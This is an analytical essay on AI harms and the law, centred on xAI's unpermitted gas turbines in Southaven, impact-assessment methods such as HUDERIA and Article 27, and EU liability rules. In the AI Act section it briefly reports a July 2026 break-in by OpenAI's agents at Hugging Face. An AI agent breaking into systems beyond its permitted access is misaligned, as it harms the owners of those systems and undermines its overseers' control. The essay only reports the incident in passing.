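xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok and now part of SpaceX, opened its first Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, and ran gas turbines there without an air permit. In 2025 the local authorities granted a permit for 15 turbines, on condition that they used selective catalytic reduction (SCR), a process that removes most of the nitrogen oxides from exhaust.

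For its second data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state's environmental regulator had told the company in July 2025 that the turbines needed no permit. It considered them "mobile" because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. The site had 18 that summer and 57 by June 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). By May their combined capacity was comparable to that of the largest nuclear reactor in the United States. The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by lawyers suing the company.

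Qiang and colleagues used two satellites to compare nitrogen dioxide around the turbines in 2026 with levels on the same days and hours in the two previous years. From April to July, levels were about 50% higher, the most unusual increase at any of 656 urban locations in the country since 2020. The increase grew as turbines arrived, and its location shifted with the wind. Two older power plants nearby could not explain the increase, because they would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did.

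About 116,100 people live in the area with the clearest increase, two-thirds of them in Tennessee, which had no say in authorising the turbines. Of these residents, 76% are Black, 27% live below the poverty line and about 30,000 are children.

These findings are based on measurements, but a satellite measures the gas in a whole column of air, not what people breathe at street level, and the nearest official monitor that had recently been working is 25 kilometres away. Using a model, Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause 4.4 early deaths a year, 82% of them outside Mississippi and half of them more than about 150 kilometres away. A newer estimate of how dangerous fine particles are would raise the figure to 8.5. Neither figure includes childhood asthma or the effects of ozone.

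Once they included sulphur dioxide and soot, they found that the turbines did about as much harm to health as the same amount of electricity from the regional grid, because the grid still burns coal. But xAI could have done much less harm than the grid, since nearly all the harm came from turbines without SCR. Fitting it to them would prevent about 88% of the deaths.

The turbines' "temporary" label helps explain why xAI did not have to fit selective catalytic reduction (SCR). Over a turbine's one or two years in Southaven, SCR costs more than the illness it prevents. Over the 30 years that the turbine may run at successive sites, the benefits are about one and a half times the cost. A regulator who considers each stay separately could therefore reject SCR every time. Under Mississippi's removal timetable, most of the cleaner turbines leave first, at the end of 2026, while most of the others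 may stay until some point between March and July 2027.

The NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. It wants the court to stop the turbines until they have permits, order pollution controls and impose fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. By its account, the 27 turbines then on site could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The estimate by Qiang and colleagues for the larger fleet of April to July works out at about 1,900 metric tons a year, and Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons. The alleged figures are for potential emissions, which are normally higher than actual emissions.

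The US government sided with xAI, arguing that the military uses Grok and that private groups cannot pursue such a case over the government's objection. Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but ruled on 19 October that the government could not end it. On 30 October she also refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" and that the advice from Mississippi's regulator did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

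The ruling is a serious setback for xAI, but it does not decide whether the company broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). Webull reports that the government has asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, and that the court postponed an August hearing on shutting the turbines down. xAI is also building a permanent plant with 41 turbines, which must have SCR and continuous monitoring. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the board upheld the plant's permit after a hearing on 9 and 10 November.

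Other disputes are at an earlier stage. Mississippi regulators say the company could face $6.1 million in fines over alleged breaches of its water permits, according to *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026). Residents have brought a proposed class action over noise, which Law360 describes in *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. Akers reports in *Nashville attorney among representation in lawsuit involving Memphis xAI data center* that neighbours of the Memphis site have filed another class action.

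### Can climate benefits make up for local harm?

AI may also prevent emissions. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the IEA estimated that wide adoption of existing AI applications, such as programs that balance power grids or save fuel in factories and lorries, could avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. That would be more than four times the emissions from data centres' electricity that year, which the IEA put at about 300 million tonnes, up from 180 million in 2025.

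But the figure of 1.4 billion tonnes assumes that companies and governments adopt these tools widely, and the IEA said that nothing was currently driving them to do so. Eco-Business reports that in 2026 adoption still lagged far behind the growth of data centres. Data centres, meanwhile, are already producing emissions. People may also use more energy services if these become cheaper, and oil companies use AI to find and extract more oil.

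Crediting these savings to the AI industry as a whole is also a problem, because many of the useful programs are small and specialised. A grid operator can forecast tomorrow's wind well without a data centre the size of Colossus 2, so the forecast does not justify the turbines in Southaven. To claim a saving for a large chatbot, its developer would have to show that the saving would not have happened without it.

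Even a proven saving could offset only some kinds of harm. Carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, so a tonne avoided in Norway can make up for a tonne emitted in Mississippi. But nitrogen dioxide mainly harms people near its source, so making a Norwegian factory more efficient doesn't reduce the pollution that a child with asthma breathes in south Memphis.

One could reply that societies often accept this kind of exchange, since airports and motorways also harm their neighbours for the benefit of others. European human rights law partly supports this argument. In *Hatton and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights allowed the British government to weigh the economic value of night flights at Heathrow against the sleep of people living nearby, and found no violation of their right to private life. Benefits elsewhere can therefore help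 to justify a local burden, but they do not remove it, and the Court gave weight to the government's efforts to study and limit the noise.

The trade-off in Southaven is also largely unnecessary. xAI could have had the same computing power with selective catalytic reduction (SCR) on every turbine, as it already had on 14 of them. Any benefit Grok brings to the climate or the economy does not explain why the other turbines lacked SCR.

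### What companies have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to document each model's energy consumption. If they do not know the figure, they may estimate it from the computing power they used. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who do not comply.

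Under this rule, developers must give regulators the documentation on request but need not publish it, and most free open-source models are exempt. Developers who use the standard form in the Commission's voluntary code of practice report the energy used to train a model. For everyday use, they report only how much computation a benchmark task takes, so a regulator could not work out how much energy a model's users consume in a year. The rule does not cover water, air pollutants or mining.

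A separate EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their electricity, water, renewable energy and waste heat every year. The public sees totals for each country, not for each site, and the reports do not distinguish AI from other computing. A resident could not use either law to find out how much pollution a particular AI system causes on her street.

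California requires large companies that do business there to report their greenhouse gas emissions, starting in 2026. A company-wide total of greenhouse gases doesn't show how much nitrogen dioxide a single site emits, so Han and colleagues want companies to add air pollutants and their health effects, broken down by region, to their existing energy reports.

Near Southaven, the two older power plants report hourly emissions to the EPA, but xAI's temporary turbines do not. Mississippi also left the turbines out of its draft plan for controlling ozone in the county, even though the plan projects emissions as far ahead as 2036. Officials could have used satellite data instead, since Qiang and colleagues calculate that the increase in pollution was already detectable by satellite in May 2026, two months into the fleet's main expansion.

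## How much harm is too much, and how is it assessed before a system is used?

After pollution, crashes or missed cancers have been measured, a government must still decide how much of each to allow. The primer's ban on all adverse impacts would rule out almost any useful system, so a workable version of the principle has to accept some harm. Someone also has to estimate that harm before the system hurts anyone.

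### Four readings of the standard

Suppose an ambulance service covers a city of 900,000 people and some hill villages with 20,000. Human dispatchers decide where each ambulance goes, and 40 people a year die because help arrives too late. A new program moves idle ambulances to wherever it expects the next call, which is nearly always the city. Ten fewer people die each year in the city, and one more dies in the villages.

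If the principle forbids all harm, the service cannot use the program, and ten people a year die who could have lived. The view that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one does little to justify this outcome, because the service decides where to send its ambulances with or without the program, and people die waiting for one in both cases.

A less strict reading forbids only serious harm to anyone's rights. Whether the program is allowed then depends on when the harm is assessed. Before the launch, each villager faces an extra 1 in 20,000 risk of death per year, but by the end of the year one villager has died. The philosopher Johann Frick argued in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) for judging such policies by each person's prospects beforehand, which would make the program easier to justify to the villagers. However, a developer could then excuse any number of deaths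 by spreading the risk across enough people.

The principle could also mean reducing harm as far as is reasonably practicable, a standard from British workplace safety law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a miner killed by a collapsing tunnel wall, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose keeping one more ambulance in the villages would save the extra villager and cost £500,000 a year. British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million when they assess road schemes, so the service would have to pay for the ambulance. If the only remedy cost £50 million, the service could run the program without it.

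This standard has no upper limit, so Britain's Health and Safety Executive added one. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it suggested that an activity should not normally expose members of the public to an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and that an annual risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The villagers' extra risk lies between these two levels, where the activity is tolerable only if the operator has taken every reasonable precaution.

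Finally, the principle might require only that a system's benefits exceed its harm overall. The program passes easily, but it would also pass if it killed nine villagers to save ten city residents. The service would have no reason to pay for the village ambulance, because the benefits already exceed the harm. This reading also doesn't account for who bears the risk. Each villager's risk rises 4.5 times as much as each city resident's falls, and the same villages bear the added risk every year.

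German law limits this kind of arithmetic. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. In 2017 a German government ethics commission on automated driving rejected offsetting one victim against another in an unavoidable crash, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

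The best reading seems to be that harm must be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable, with a cap on each person's risk. This is close to the "reasonable minimum" of risk that the European Court of Human Rights expects of states, and it protects the villagers without sacrificing the ten people in the city. It still needs a fairness rule, because risks below the cap can fall repeatedly on the same disadvantaged group.

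### Compared with what?

The ten deaths prevented and the one caused are counted by comparing the program with human dispatchers. Compared with having no dispatchers at all, the program causes no deaths and prevents a great many. It might lead to more deaths than spending the same money on more ambulances would.

The German commission would license driverless cars only if they caused less harm than human drivers. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2025), a set of questions for people assessing AI systems, uses a wider comparison. Its questions cover what other approaches could meet the same need, what flaws the existing system has, and what would be lost by not going ahead.

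Comparing a system with current practice is usually fair, but a bad system can look acceptable when current practice is also bad. A chatbot that answers suicidal users poorly may be better than nothing for those who would otherwise have had no help, but worse than a telephone helpline for those who would otherwise have called one. Its developer therefore needs evidence about what users would have done without it.

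Current practice is also the wrong measure where people already have a right to something better. If hospital staff had always underestimated how ill Black patients were, a program that did the same would add no harm, but the patients could still complain of discrimination.

### When nobody knows the risk

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, if serious or irreversible environmental damage is threatened, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Supporters of applying this principle to AI can point out that developers know more about their systems than the public does and profit from releasing them early. It therefore seems fair to require developers to produce the evidence about risks.

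The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because refusing a technology also carries risks. If the ambulance program works as expected, each year of delay results in nine deaths that it would have prevented.

Precaution can still be justified. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the program causes one death a year in the villages, and a 20% chance that it causes 30 because it misjudges travel times on mountain roads. On average it still saves a net 3.2 lives a year (0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 20), so someone who looked only at the average would start it today.

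The service could instead run the program for three months without acting on its advice, and compare its choices with the dispatchers'. If the program is good, the delay means losing a quarter of the nine lives it would save in a year, or 1.8 lives after weighting by the 80% chance that it is good. If the program is bad, the test prevents 20 deaths for each year the fault would otherwise have gone unnoticed, or 4 after weighting by the 20% chance that it is bad. Assuming the test reliably reveals the fault, it is worth doing if the service would otherwise have taken more than about five and a half months to notice.

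The case for precaution is therefore strongest where harm is slow to appear or impossible to undo, and weaker where an operator can watch the system closely and switch it off the same day. The Council of Europe's questions include releasing a system in stages as a way to limit harm. This is often a good compromise, but it does not help if the first failure could be catastrophic.

### From a 2021 proposal to HUDERIA

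CAHAI's policy group asked the Alan Turing Institute to turn the group's outline for an impact assessment into a practical method. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) delivered *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* that September. It combines the technical checks that software engineers use with human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing, tracking and accounting for harm to rights.

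The proposal had four parts: a preliminary risk analysis, engagement with the people affected, an impact assessment, and an "assurance case". The assurance case was a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system met goals such as safety and fairness. The Council of Europe kept the first three parts in HUDERIA but made the fourth a plan for mitigating harm, which the 2021 proposal had included in the impact assessment.

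According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page, the Committee of Ministers approved the methodology in February 2025 and the supporting questions a year later. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains both, and users may adopt all, part or none of it.

An ambulance service that followed the whole method would begin with context analysis. Its team would describe the program's purpose and data, list everyone it might affect, and look for risk factors, such as having few past calls from the villages. It would also answer the "zero questions" about whether to use AI at all: whether existing methods would do the job better, whether the effects would be fair across groups, and whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Even if the benefits are large, the team must separately consider whether the system is incompatible with human rights. If the analysis shows little risk, the team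 can stop there.

Stakeholder engagement means involving the people affected. A villager, for example, might point out that snow closes the main road every winter, which the program's designers in the city had not considered. Before these conversations, team members consider how their own backgrounds might limit what they notice. The Council of Europe lets users decide whether to carry out this step.

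The risk and impact assessment then examines each possible harm using four variables:

- Scale is how serious the harm is. A late ambulance can mean death, and the danger is greater for old people and those with heart disease.
- Scope covers how many people the harm affects and for how long. The team should also look at exposure, the proportion of a group that suffers the harm, because a small number of deaths can be a large share of a small village.
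- Reversibility is how far people can return to their earlier situation or an equivalent one. A death is irreversible, whereas an unnecessary hour in a waiting room is soon over.
- Probability is how likely the harm is, which the team can estimate from data and expert judgment.

Severity combines scale, scope and reversibility. Teams also consider whether a system adds to harm from many similar systems, including harm to the environment or public health. This helps them assess damage from data centres, where one program's contribution may look trivial.

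The mitigation plan follows an order of preference: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier position and, last, compensate them. The service could avoid the danger by leaving the villages under the old dispatch rules, or reduce it with the extra ambulance. Paying a dead villager's family is the last option, so under this approach the service should not treat compensation as a cheaper substitute for prevention. The team then keeps reviewing the system, since new software or a hospital closure could change the risks.

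The 2021 proposal told teams to prioritize harms by severity, with probability at most a secondary concern at that stage. The Council of Europe changed this in HUDERIA, which lets teams set priorities by both severity and probability. Using both is normal in risk management, but it makes it easier to postpone work on a grave but unlikely harm.

### Turning rights into a number

The 2021 proposal also contained a formula for the preliminary stage, before anyone has consulted the people affected. Each possible harm gets a "risk index number":

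Risk index number = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood

Gravity means the worst outcome the harm could plausibly have. The number of people is everyone the system would affect, directly or indirectly, if it reached its full intended scale. For the risk of death from the ambulance program, the calculation might look like this:

| Part of the score | Possible values | Ambulance program |
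|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 1 (minor), 2 (serious), 3 (critical), 4 (catastrophic) | 4 |
| People affected | 0.5 (up to 10,000), 1 (up to 100,000), 1.5 (up to 1 million), 2 (more) | 1.5 |
| Likelihood | 1 (unlikely), 2 (possible), 3 (likely), 4 (very likely) | 3 |
| Total | 2.5 to 10 | 8.5 |

A total of up to 5 is low, 5.5 to 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high. At 8.5, the service would have to consult experts and the people affected about whether it could make the risk tolerable. The score does not ban the program, and the calculation does not include the ten lives the program saves.

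The total depends on judgments that the scales leave open. The program is likely to cause some villager's death in a given year, which gives a likelihood score of 3, but it is very unlikely to cause any particular villager's death, which gives a score of 1. Using 1 instead of 3 lowers the total to 6.5. Leslie and colleagues misapply their own scale in one example, where they describe a serious and likely harm from a system affecting up to 10,000 people as "high risk", although its score of 5.5 falls in their moderate band.

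The environmental part of the scale is even cruder, because it counts "harm to the biosphere" as catastrophic with no minimum amount. Taken literally, this means a little extra carbon dioxide is as severe as a death.

Critics worry that scoring allows people to trade rights away, and the formula partly supports this concern. A very likely minor harm from a system affecting over a million people scores 7 (1 + 2 + 4), which is higher than the score for a possible death from a system affecting up to 10,000 people, 6.5 (4 + 0.5 + 2).

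Leslie and colleagues anticipated the objection and wrote that no calculation of costs and benefits can capture risks to human rights. They used the number only to decide how much scrutiny a project needed, and required teams to address every harm the teams found. With those limits, the formula is fairly harmless and can stop a busy team from overlooking a serious risk. The Council of Europe did not include the formula in HUDERIA, which leaves users free to choose a formula, a matrix or a purely qualitative method.

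Scores do more damage when legal safeguards depend on them. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which federal departments have had to use since 2020, was designed to cut a project's impact score by 15% if its answers about mitigation earned at least 80% of the available points. A project with a score of 55% would drop to about 47%, moving it from the third of four impact levels, where a human had to make the final decision, to the second, where the system could make it alone. Good consultation and paperwork could therefore remove the requirement for a human decision, even though the project's risks had justified it.

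In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor who advises the European Commission's research department, set out a method that avoids numbers, for researchers who want EU funding. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these researchers rate the risk to each right separately, from low to very high, and never average the results. Good privacy protection therefore cannot offset a danger to life. The Catalan data protection authority released a free tool in October 2026 that also rates each right separately (Rijo, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, 2026).

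Rating each right separately does not stop people from trading one person's right against another's. If the ambulance service gave the right to life a single rating for the whole region, the gain in the city could hide the loss in the villages. To show that loss, the service would need to rate the city and the villages separately.

### What Article 27 of the AI Act requires

HUDERIA is voluntary, but Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will make a narrower assessment compulsory from 2 December 2027. The article applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use AI for purposes the Act lists as high-risk, except critical infrastructure. It also applies to companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Dispatching ambulances is on the list, so a public ambulance service that used AI for dispatch would have to comply.

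As set out in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, an unofficial copy of the article, the organisation must describe six things before first use:

- how it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

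The organisation sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, and updates them if the facts change. Article 27 does not require the authority's approval, and unlike HUDERIA it does not mention alternatives to AI, reversibility or the environment. Under Article 27 alone, the ambulance service could report truthfully that one more villager would die each year, describe its complaints procedure, and start the program. Other parts of the Act and the right to life might still prevent this.

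The European Parliament's 2023 version would have gone further, covering foreseeable environmental harm and barring organisations from using a system if they could not find a detailed plan to mitigate the risks. It would also have required them to involve representatives of the people affected, as far as possible. The final Act only suggests such involvement, in Recital 96, as *Proposing PaFRIA* points out, and a recital imposes no duty.

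Many of the systems most relevant to life and integrity are also outside Article 27. Driverless cars and most AI medical devices fall under product safety rules instead, and a social media feed like Ella's or an ordinary companion chatbot is not on the high-risk list. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) objects that Article 27 deals with effects on rights only indirectly, through risks of harm. This matters most for mental integrity, because manipulation might violate a person's right without making them ill.

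An amending law relaxed Article 27 slightly in July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The older text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, required the assessment to "complement" any data protection assessment the organisation had already done. Organisations may now refer to that assessment or copy relevant parts of it, which saves duplication. But Mantelero found that data protection assessments address other rights only to a limited extent, according to Rijo. An assessment made largely of copied passages could therefore cover the security of patients' records in detail while barely examining how the system affects their chances of survival.

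The form that organisations will have to fill in is not yet final. On 16 November 2026, the European Commission announced a public consultation on the draft, open until 15 January 2027, and invited organisations to try it on their own systems (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, had asked for public consultation on the form.

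### Do assessments change decisions?

No published study appears to show whether HUDERIA or Article 27 assessments change what organisations do. This is unsurprising for Article 27, since the duty has not begun. A convincing study would compare what an organisation planned before its assessment with what it did afterwards, and would ideally include similar projects that had no assessment.

Experience with a Dutch method that guides government teams through a discussion of rights suggests that the process matters as much as the form. CECU (2025), a Spanish consumer federation, praised the method for encouraging reflection but warned that it becomes superficial without someone to lead the discussion. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) warns against a one-off compliance document and recommends tracking errors and complaints once the system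 is running.

The Australian government launched its Robodebt scheme in 2015 even though lawyers in the social services department had advised in late 2014 that the scheme's income averaging was inconsistent with the law. Another assessment form would hardly have helped unless someone outside the department had seen the answers and had the power to act on them.

Courts can supply that power. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because their data protection assessment was deficient. The police had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. But courts reviewing an assessment usually examine whether the organisation looked properly at the risk, and much less often whether it made a good choice. In 1989 the US Supreme Court said that the law requiring environmental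 assessments in America prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Article 27 has the same weakness, so the limit on how much harm a system may do has to come from other sources, such as safety standards, bans on particular uses, or the right to life.

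## Who must prevent the harm, and who answers when it happens?

An impact assessment achieves little if nobody can make the organisation act on it. For most algorithmic systems, that organisation is a private company, and human rights treaties do not give people a direct claim against companies.

Suppose Ella, the fifteen-year-old whose video app kept showing her clips about heartbreak, lives in Belgium and develops severe depression. Her parents can sue the app's owner in a national court or ask a regulator to act. They can also complain about Belgium to the European Court of Human Rights, but only by arguing that Belgian law or its enforcement failed to protect her.

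### What a state must do about a company

Companies did not sign the European Convention, so it affects them only through the state's positive obligations to make rules, check that companies follow them, tell the public about known dangers, and give injured people a remedy.

*K.U. v. Finland* (2008) shows how this works online. In 1999 somebody posted a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and a man wrote to the boy offering to meet. The internet provider would not reveal who had posted it, and Finnish law gave the police no power to make it do so. The Court held that Finland had violated Article 8, because the gap in the law exposed the boy to a threat to his physical and mental welfare. The newness of the internet did not excuse the gap, since the risk of such abuse was already well known. The Court might also rule against a government that still has no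 rules for companion chatbots.

The duty to inform has its own case law. In *Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998), people living about a kilometre from a chemical factory won because the authorities had not given them the information they needed to judge the danger. By analogy, a regulator that learned from incident reports that a popular chatbot was making psychosis worse could hardly withhold those reports.

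### What the UN expects of companies

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights on 16 June 2011. Their three parts cover the state's duty to protect people from abuse by companies, the company's responsibility to respect human rights, and access to a remedy. A later Human Rights Council text still calls states "the primary duty-bearers".

A company's responsibility depends on how it is involved in the harm. An insurer that wrongly refuses nursing care because of a program's prediction causes the harm. The developer contributes to the harm if it sold the program knowing its predictions were too low. Both should stop their part in the harm and help to put things right. A pension fund that owns shares in the insurer is only linked to the harm, and should use whatever influence it has.

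Two UN reports applied the principles to AI in 2025. One, on technology companies, recommended that states require due diligence throughout an AI system's life, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. The other, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), covered governments and companies that buy AI systems. Buyers cannot hand their responsibility to the seller, although some try. After the Spanish data protection authority fined the national football league over biometric checks in stadiums, the league replied that it was not the one processing the data.

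The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights also recommended shifting the burden of proof, so that companies and public authorities would have to answer for AI-related harm without the victim first proving everything. This is sensible because victims usually don't have the company's logs, but it is still only a recommendation.

In June 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights turned from the duties of companies to those of states. García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* summarises the argument that due diligence is an old duty in international law, and that a state "ought to know" of any AI risk that the scientific literature already documents. Where officials cannot adequately assess or reduce a risk in a sensitive area such as welfare or policing, they may have to do without the system. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*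 reports that states must also regulate developers, data brokers and infrastructure providers.

This is far broader than the *Osman* test, since no identifiable person has to be in danger. It is convincing for well-documented failures. After Robodebt, no government could credibly claim not to know that income averaging produces false debts. It gives less guidance on social media feeds, where the literature is divided. García Salamanca also notes that the High Commissioner proposed no binding way to enforce any of this and ended by offering states advice.

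### What is left of the EU's due diligence law

The European Union tried to turn the UN standard for companies into law. Its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 required large companies to look for, prevent and remedy harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations and among their suppliers. An amending directive of February 2026 cut it back heavily before it had applied to any company.

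The duty now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, up from the 2024 thresholds of 1,000 employees and €450 million. It also covers non-EU companies that earn more than €1.5 billion in the EU. It starts in July 2029. National authorities will be able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, but the EU-wide rule on compensating victims and the duty to adopt a climate transition plan are gone.

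The largest technology companies exceed the directive's threshold, but most makers of companion apps do not. Even for the large companies, the directive covers a product's supply chain and its distribution, transport and storage, but not what happens when customers use it. It might therefore help a villager whose river was polluted by a mine supplying copper for servers, but it probably would not help Ella's parents.

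### Harm that crosses borders

A California company can injure someone in Belgium without having an office there, and the United States is not a party to the European Convention. Belgium's duty is reasonably clear, because Ella is within its jurisdiction and it can regulate what companies offer there, but the duty of the company's home state is much less clear.

The UN Human Rights Committee wrote in General Comment 36 that states must ensure that activities on their territory, including those of companies, respect the right to life of people abroad on whom those activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but has long maintained that the covenant applies only to people on its own territory. The High Commissioner's 2026 report warns of gaps where no single state oversees a system whose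 data, developers and users are in different countries. It gives the example of exploitative work in data labelling.

Content moderators in Kenya sued Meta there over their dismissal and over working conditions that they say left many of them with post-traumatic stress disorder. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over a foreign company. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal let the cases continue, without deciding whether Meta was liable.

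EU law imposes duties on companies according to the market they serve. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that supply AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output used there, but it gives no such protection to people elsewhere. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights objects that companies may still export systems that the Act bans within the EU.

### The AI Act's safety rules

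The AI Act's conditions for AI systems it classes as high-risk are much like those the European Court expects for dangerous activities. Developers must manage known and foreseeable risks, use suitable data, keep logs, write usable instructions, allow for human oversight, and make their systems adequately accurate and secure. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery and safety software for transport networks as examples of high-risk systems.

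The Act's rules for listed high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law that relaxed Article 27, postponed both. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

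| Rules | Start |
|---|---|
| Bans, including on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as emergency dispatch | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as surgical robots | 2 August 2028 |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only gave itself more time, and calls the other changes "more cosmetic than real". She objects that the Act demands too much. Patients could make the opposite objection, that a surgical robot can operate for an extra year without these rules. Existing medical device law still protects patients during the delay.

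The Act also makes developers report serious incidents. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because indirect harm counts, if a doctor withholds treatment because a program misread a scan, the developer must report any serious harm that results, even though the doctor made the decision. A report is due within 15 days in most cases and within 10 after a death.

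Probably no one has to file such reports before December 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the amending law did not change it. But the article applies to developers of "high-risk" systems, and the section of the Act that defines "high-risk" now takes effect in December 2027.

As Freshfields points out, developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. This rule could cover a chatbot conversation that ends in a death. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that developers had to report the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but may not have to report later incidents. In November the Commission questioned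 OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The mention of the environment covers less than it appears to. The gas turbines at Southaven harmed people while working as xAI intended, and Grok did not malfunction. So pollution of that kind, however serious, is not an "incident" in an AI system.

### The Digital Services Act

Ella's feed is not high-risk under the AI Act, but another EU law, the Digital Services Act, fits it better. This law requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year. These risks include "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being", along with risks to children and public health. They must then reduce the risks, for instance by changing their design or recommendation systems,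 and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

This comes closer than any other binding law to the primer's requirement that AI must not harm wellbeing. It covers effects short of illness, and a regulator can act without identifying a victim. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the law through addictive design, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It also considered that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features affected users' wellbeing. TikTok rejected the findings.

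One weakness of the law is that platforms assess their own products, and the Commission can more easily show that an assessment was thin than that the remaining risk was too high. Another is that the duty covers a chatbot only as far as it works as a platform or search engine, and leaves out small companion apps, which can harm their users as much as large ones. People can seek compensation under the Act for damage caused by a breach, but they must prove the damage and its cause under national law.

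### Software as a defective product

From 9 December 2026, a new EU Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation for injuries caused by software. The 1985 directive it replaces left unclear whether software was a product. The new one explicitly covers software and AI systems, whether or not people pay for them, except for free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

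The victim has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Judges must consider how people can be expected to use the product, how its ability to keep learning affects its safety, and the needs of the group it is meant for, which for Ella's app includes teenagers.

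Under the directive, damage includes "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. Ella's depression would qualify if a doctor diagnosed it, but a month of gloom and poor sleep would not. The directive is therefore narrower on this point than Article 8, which did not require the humiliated pupil in an earlier case to be ill.

The rules on evidence help her most. If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its internal tests. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If a product is defective and the injury is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused it. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut each presumption.

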